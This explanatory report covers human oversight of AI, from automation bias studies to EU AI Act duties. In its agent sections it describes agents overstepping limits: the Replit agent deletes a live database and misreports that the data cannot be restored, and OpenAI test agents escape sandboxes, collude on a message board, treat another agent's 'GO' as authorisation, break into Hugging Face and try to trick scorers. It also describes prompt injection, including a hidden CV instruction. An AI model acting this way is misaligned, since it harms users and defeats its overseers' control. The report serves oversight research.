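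Even when an investigator was involved, 44 per cent of fraud findings were reversed on review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to one practice, averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have been earning while claiming.

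An investigator who accepted the averaging rule would have confirmed the accusation no matter how carefully they checked the sums, so the agency needed to change the rule. Another 15 per cent of reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. An investigator with enough time could have done that before the accusation.

Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a new law required human verification. Given the 44 per cent, that requirement alone would not have prevented many of the false accusations.

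### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials be allowed to depart from its advice, and others called for "meaningful" oversight. He found that the policies assumed people could correct algorithms, but most research suggested that they could not do so reliably. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores that favoured release, so more people were held in jail.

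His second argument is that such a rule makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the agency can point to an official who has the final say. When the algorithm does harm, that official takes the blame, even though senior managers chose the system and designed the job.

Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of real oversight. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and officials override 150 to appear independent, at least 100 of those overrides are mistakes. Green thinks an agency that distrusts an algorithm enough to want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

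Green proposes replacing the duty on individual officials with a requirement that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Under this rule, Michigan would have had to defend its wage averaging before accusing anyone.

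Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators have caught machine errors in some settings. They add that oversight can work if the overseer meets four conditions. The examples of failure here are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | How a fraud investigator might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to change what the system does or its effects | The computer sends the penalty letter before the investigator opens the file |
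| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The file shows quarterly wages but not weekly ones |
| Self-control | Being able to pay attention, decide and act | The investigator is exhausted after a double shift |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | The investigator's bonus rises with each fraud confirmed |

They add that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This is relevant to Green's worry about blame, because an investigator who never had the weekly wage figures could not fairly be blamed for missing the error.

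The four conditions don't refute Green. They are partly a matter of definition, since one can always say that a reviewer who failed lacked enough knowledge or attention. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough, or show that agencies usually meet the conditions. So Green's demand for evidence before an algorithm goes into use is still reasonable, and the conditions help specify what that evidence should cover.

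### Planted errors and lighter workloads

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the outputs they check, then removing those errors before they take effect. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 69 per cent. The company also has to include outputs it knows to be correct, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything. Measuring how often reviewers override correct outputs takes a larger sample. If a reviewer overrides three of 100, the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so the test can't establish whether it is above or below the 3.2 per cent break-even point in the opening example.

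Planted errors are better established as a way to measure how well people catch errors than as a way to help them improve. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with system errors helped people to spot them later, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify. Experience of errors may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians struggled to learn from feedback showing that an AI system had misclassified fictitious patients.

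Limiting reviewers' workload is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) bases its advice on design workshops and theories of motivating work, and Sterz and colleagues likewise recommend jobs that aren't too demanding or too dull. Neither source establishes how many cases a reviewer can handle. Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day at five minutes each would take about 12 people working seven hours each, so many companies would rather send reviewers only the doubtful cases.

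Letting an AI system withhold some predictions brings a new risk, because people also react when it gives none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an inaccurate AI system. Its predictions made their treatment decisions less accurate, and withholding some of those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when the system gave no prediction, clinicians were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

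### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's output first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The company can avoid this by asking for the reviewer's own answer beforehand. It can then also tell whether a reviewer who got a case wrong was wrong from the start or switched to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person began with the right answer and abandoned it for wrong advice.

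*Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining people's independent judgements with the AI's improves accuracy compared with showing people the AI's advice. An example shows why this can work. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person gets 100 wrong and the AI gets 50 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about five cases and they will disagree in about 140. A second person who settles those disagreements with 90 per cent accuracy will get about 14 wrong. Together with the five cases that both got wrong, that makes about 19 errors, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

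In practice, cases that are hard for the person are often hard for the AI too. If both are wrong in 25 cases, the total rises to 35. The method also takes a lot of work, since someone has to judge every case from scratch, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it forces them to think first. Independence is also not always necessary for a good result. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial saw the program's marks as they read scans, and still found more cancers.

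### Showing how confident the AI is

Companies often add a confidence score or an explanation to show reviewers where to look. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, neither made a significant difference on average. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it could not establish that the explanations caused those gains. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays changed how often people followed the advice without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

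A supporting citation can make an AI system's advice more persuasive even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it came with a citation and 34 per cent when it did not. Doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 per cent when it had none.

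*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the Pakistani trial, three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

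The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show which part helped. The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families, not just from ChatGPT's own confidence, which gave the physicians something close to a second opinion. The light should work less well on mistakes that all the models share, because it could then be green beside a wrong answer.

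## How do companies supervise AI agents?

The physicians in those trials judged one recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they had decided. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, and some take effect immediately. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from coding agents.

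### From request to release

In an invented example, an online shop sometimes refunds a cancelled order twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault.

The shop first decides what the agent can access. It lets the agent read the shop's code and edit a separate copy, but gives it no password for the payment system or the live customer database. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The agent should not be able to waive these restrictions.

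The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with made-up order data and no open connection to the internet. The software asks the developer for approval before running some commands. An automated monitor, often another AI model, checks the agent's actions and blocks or reports suspicious ones.

When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the main code. The shop then releases the new version to 1 per cent of customers and can stop the release and restore the old version if refunds start to fail.

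| Control | Error it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent tries to delete live customer records | Damage to files that the agent is allowed to edit |
| Sandbox | A test run sends 5,000 refunds, all to made-up customers | A fault that appears only with real orders |
| Approval of single actions | A command that would erase the developer's unsaved work | A harmful command that looks like the 80 before it |
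| Automated monitoring | An upload of the shop's code to a public website | Harm that results from a series of ordinary-looking steps |
| Human code review | A fix that prevents double refunds by blocking valid ones | A subtle flaw in a change too long to read closely |
| Stopping and undoing | A release that makes refunds fail | Money already paid out or data already leaked |

Combining controls helps most when they have different weaknesses. An AI reviewer may overlook the same flaw as the coding agent if both run on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together.

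### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every file change and command. Users therefore could not start a large task and leave it to run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to engage more with a decision about the whole task. Many users also avoided the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

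To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. (Approving it did no damage.) Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides what to block. The published totals give this breakdown:

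| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught only 89.6 per cent, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent early on but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

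The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the study may underestimate how careful developers are. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this comparison. Still, Anthropic would have to be very wrong for the testers to have outperformed auto mode.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

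Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier can block Claude Code's actions. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. An attacker who adapted them to the current system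 might do better, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did by adapting attacks to other published defences.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download a package needed for its tests, and the package secretly sends out private data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, because downloading a package is such an ordinary step.

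### Letting the agent run

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from beginners. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is the work that Claude does between starting and stopping.)

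Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an interruption does not show that the user caught an error. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32 per cent of interruptions, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. New users may also interrupt less because they can redirect Claude whenever it asks for approval.

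Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73 per cent involved a human in some way and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude made these classifications from limited information that did not include any later checks. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer.

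### More code than people can review

Even if nobody approves individual commands, a person can still review the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

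The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The team's main estimate of the increase associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

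The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The rounded figures below are calculated from the paper's percentages, for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
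| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Merge and revert rates barely reflected this change. The merge rate fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality did not decline.

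A merge rate measures how much code passes review, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have stopped looking closely. A revert rate counts only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo instead of repair. Neither rate accounts for undiscovered security holes, or for code that works now but that no employee understands well enough to change later.

A steady rate can also hide a growing number of mistakes. If two of 100 pull requests are reversals, and later six of 310 are, the rate is still about 2 per cent, but the company has three times as many known mistakes to deal with.

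Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The team could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next two weeks, which offers some reassurance.

This result comes from one company with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so others may not see the same gain in output. Companies that do will need to decide which code people must still read, and to do so before a backlog limits what they can review.

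### Replit's deleted database

Supervision can fail when an agent does not follow its user's instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

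The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it could do so much damage only because it had permission to alter live data. Repeating the instruction would not have removed that permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. With that separation, an agent that ignores the same instruction can destroy only test data. Lemkin recovered the data because the deletion could be undone, although the agent had said it could not.

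### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured hacking ability, so OpenAI ran them without safeguards that it uses for customers. Unlike Lemkin's agent, these agents were supposed to be in isolated sandboxes without internet access.

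Permissions were too broad inside OpenAI. Many sandboxes used the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents that should have worked separately used the service to leave messages for one another. The agents later exploited flaws to gain administrator rights.

The sandboxes failed to contain the agents because the package service they shared had its own internet connection, and the agents found ways to send requests through it.

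Supervision failed several times. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. People also missed chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After the package service crashed on 4 July, security staff found that agents had taken it over. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July even though the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant.

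The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The tests themselves made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on any task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheated answers. OpenAI says its version of the scoring system did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the extra effort made no difference.

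An approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In one exchange, an agent paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents refused to take part.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May, June and early July, so the public account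 of those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed them.

### New controls and training pauses

OpenAI has since reduced internet access from its research systems and begun placing risky tests in sandboxes with two independent layers of network protection. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to agents misusing the package service and still let the test continue. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

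OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so this result does not show how well the monitors would detect a different incident.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

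Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses gave engineers time to make repairs but did not guarantee that the repairs would work. On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

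### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this proposal because it hopes to be one of those evaluators, but the incident's timing supports its argument, since the model responsible was never meant for release.

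By December 2026, Anthropic had begun giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the access in October for a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

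OpenAI had not gone as far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

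Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will have to leave much of Anthropic's work unread. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Even so, a small team with access to internal incident reports could find missed warnings like OpenAI's, which a test of the finished model would not reveal.

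### Should people set limits instead of approving each action?

Anthropic's experiment strongly supports asking people to approve fewer actions. If an agent runs 500 commands in a day and 0.8 per cent are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for agents in general, only four are irreversible. A developer who approves those four instead of all 500 has enough time to consider each one. Fixed limits also apply equally to every command, while the testers' attention faded after a few dozen.

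The argument against having people handle only exceptions is that they depend on something else to recognise them. In a hypothetical company, agents run a million commands a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If auto mode catches 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, 11 still get through every day without anyone being asked to review them. People who approved every command with the testers' accuracy would miss 86, so returning to constant approval would not solve the problem. But the 11 might include the most harmful commands, especially if an attacker has designed them to look ordinary.

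Limits can also be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's were when it let isolated sandboxes share a connected service. Referring an exception to a person achieves little if that person lets the work continue anyway, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Developers who stop following an agent's work may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the exceptions that reach them.

The evidence favours setting limits, provided that the agent cannot change them and people still approve irreversible actions. A company could keep testing its monitor with harmless copies of dangerous commands, much as it might plant errors for human reviewers. Willison would go further and deny agents access to data and tools that could cause harm if someone tricked the agent. This is safer than relying on a classifier, but it rules out some of the work companies want agents to do. For high-stakes changes to live systems,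 Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

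## What do laws and standards require?

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes actions, but its users can ignore the advice. The EU AI Act will legally require systems it classes as high-risk to have human oversight and to be accurate, robust and secure. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

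These duties do not apply yet. In July the EU postponed the 2 August 2026 deadline for Annex III systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Other parts of the Act already apply, and National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

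### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose 100 of 2,000 applicants for interview. The Act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The left-hand column below summarises what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are invented.

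| Ability required by Article 14 | What a recruiter might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A list of the jobs and languages the provider tested, and a warning if rankings suddenly change |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes examples of convincing but wrong rankings |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of whether a high score predicts good work or only resemblance to past recruits |
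| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to invite the applicant ranked 1,500th |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A button that halts the ranking before any rejection emails go out |

A recruiter with all these abilities who read only the top 100 applications could still miss the system's worst mistakes, because the good candidates it wrongly rejected are among the other 1,900. If 5 per cent of those 1,900 deserved an interview, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such candidate. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not specifically require such a sample.

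The Act also does not require a person to approve each ranking. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Act is also unusually explicit about automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences of naming this psychological concept. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, which is much easier than showing that they resist it. Physicians trained to use AI critically still did worse when given flawed advice, so an on-screen warning might satisfy the Act's wording but change very little.

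### What counts as accurate, robust and secure

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must maintain throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. But the article sets no minimum, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act does not clearly define the three terms. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but in the meantime providers choose their own.

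That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose experts read all 2,000 applications and judge 200 applicants qualified. The system's top 100 includes 80 of those 200.

| Possible measure of accuracy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invited applicants who are qualified | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants who are invited | 80 ÷ 200 | 40% |
| Share of all applicants sorted correctly | (80 + 1,780) ÷ 2,000 | 93% |

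The provider would probably prefer to advertise the 93 per cent figure, but picking 100 applicants at random would score about 86 per cent on the same measure, because most applicants are unqualified and most of them get no interview either way. The 40 per cent figure slightly understates the system's performance, since 100 interviews could reach at most half of the 200 qualified applicants. Article 15 does not specify which of these measures is relevant, or whether "qualified" should mean that experts approved of the application or that the person later did the job well, which the employer can learn only about people it hired.

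The wording on robustness is more demanding. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A provider could test whether an applicant's rank changes when the same CV arrives in another file format or describes the same job in different words. Some change is probably unavoidable, and the article does not specify how much is acceptable. It is also unclear how "as resilient as possible" fits with the "appropriate" level of robustness required a few lines earlier. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

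Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops. If the ranking system learns from recruiters' choices, and recruiters see only the people it ranked highly, the new data will keep reinforcing its earlier rankings.

The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. Examples include corrupting the training data and submitting inputs designed to cause mistakes. An applicant who hides the instruction "rank this person first" in white text on a white page seems to be making such an attempt. The duty less clearly covers an applicant who uses a chatbot to fill a CV with phrases from the job advertisement, though this may distort the ranking just as much.

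### What the provider and the employer each have to do

The provider has to build the safeguards or specify those the employer should put in place. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to use the system according to the provider's instructions. For example, the employer has to arrange for recruiters to read 60 rejected applications for each vacancy if the instructions require it, but has far less to follow if they call only for a human to oversee the results.

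The employer has its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

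This division leaves a gap, because the provider cannot give an overworked recruiter more time and the employer usually cannot correct the model. Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between provider and employer. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked about oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is assigned to oversee the system, but not whether that person has the time or authority to reject a ranking.

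### The evidence a provider would need

A convincing file for the ranking system would contain more than a description of the software. The list below is one reading of the Act and gives the main question each item leaves open.

| Evidence | Open question |
|---|---|
| A statement of the jobs, countries and languages for which the system is intended | How specific must the intended purpose be? |
| Accuracy for employers that supplied none of the training data | Which measure is relevant, and what level is appropriate? |
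| Tests with reworded, reformatted and incomplete applications | How far may an applicant's rank move? |
| Attempted attacks, including hidden instructions | How skilled an attacker must the system withstand? |
| A trial in which recruiters review rankings with planted errors | What share of the errors must they catch? |
| A plan for monitoring results after release | How large a decline requires action? |
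| A record of planned updates and their tests | Which changes require a new assessment? |

*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks on whether a provider has documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. These checks help find missing documents, but a provider whose tests went badly can still answer "yes" to both, so someone also has to decide whether the results are good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues make the related point that Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets important expectations but doesn't provide a working specification for auditing robustness.

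Test results may also not carry over from one customer to another. Suppose the provider sells the system to a supermarket and a hospital, which choose different settings. Ferrario argues that the Act itself contains no auditable test for deciding whether these two versions are the same system, and so whether evidence about one applies to the other. He recommends that providers describe the intended purpose in more precise, testable terms. "Helps employers find talent" would not meet that standard. If the description were instead "ranks applications in German for warehouse jobs", the hospital could at least see that the tests did not cover applications for nursing jobs.

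### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit, carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and verifies its design and development process. American bank supervisors expect the people who challenge a model to be independent. Annex VI does not require this, so the developers of the ranking system could end up judging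 their own work.

Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support a law, or the Commission's own substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Where neither standards nor specifications exist, a biometric system therefore needs an outside assessor, but a hiring system does not. AI built into a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

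A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA similarly lets device makers obtain approval for planned updates. The Omnibus has amended Article 43, so a provider should check the current text before choosing a procedure.

Self-assessment still carries legal risk. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority must first discover the breach, perhaps years after the system began rejecting applicants.

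### Which standards exist

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something engineers can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. Contrary evidence can overturn this "presumption of conformity", and a provider may instead show compliance in another way.

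The first standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's reference to it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or easy to oversee, because those are separate requirements.

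Standards for these qualities were still unfinished in late 2026.

| Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Accuracy and robustness | A draft exists, and separate projects on each subject began in August 2026 |
| Human oversight | No harmonised standard; the subject has moved out of the draft that used to include it |
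| Cybersecurity | Draft sent for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |

The standards on robustness are confusing even for specialists. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by Germany's standards body, includes a draft titled "Accuracy and robustness" with a summary about transparency. DIN also lists a new project on robustness alone, which began on 4 August 2026. An earlier draft listed by ISS, the Serbian standards body, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* now lists only logging as its subject. The committee seems to be splitting one large standard into several smaller ones. Until it finishes, providers can use official guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but guidance does not create a presumption of conformity.

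The standards are well behind schedule. Their original deadline was April 2025, later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that late standards could skip the final formal vote if national members had supported the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments on a draft approved this way will wait for the next version. A provider could therefore receive a presumption of conformity for following a first edition with known faults.

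### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Companies often advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor that it identifies the risks of its AI, assigns people to deal with them, checks its own work and corrects problems.

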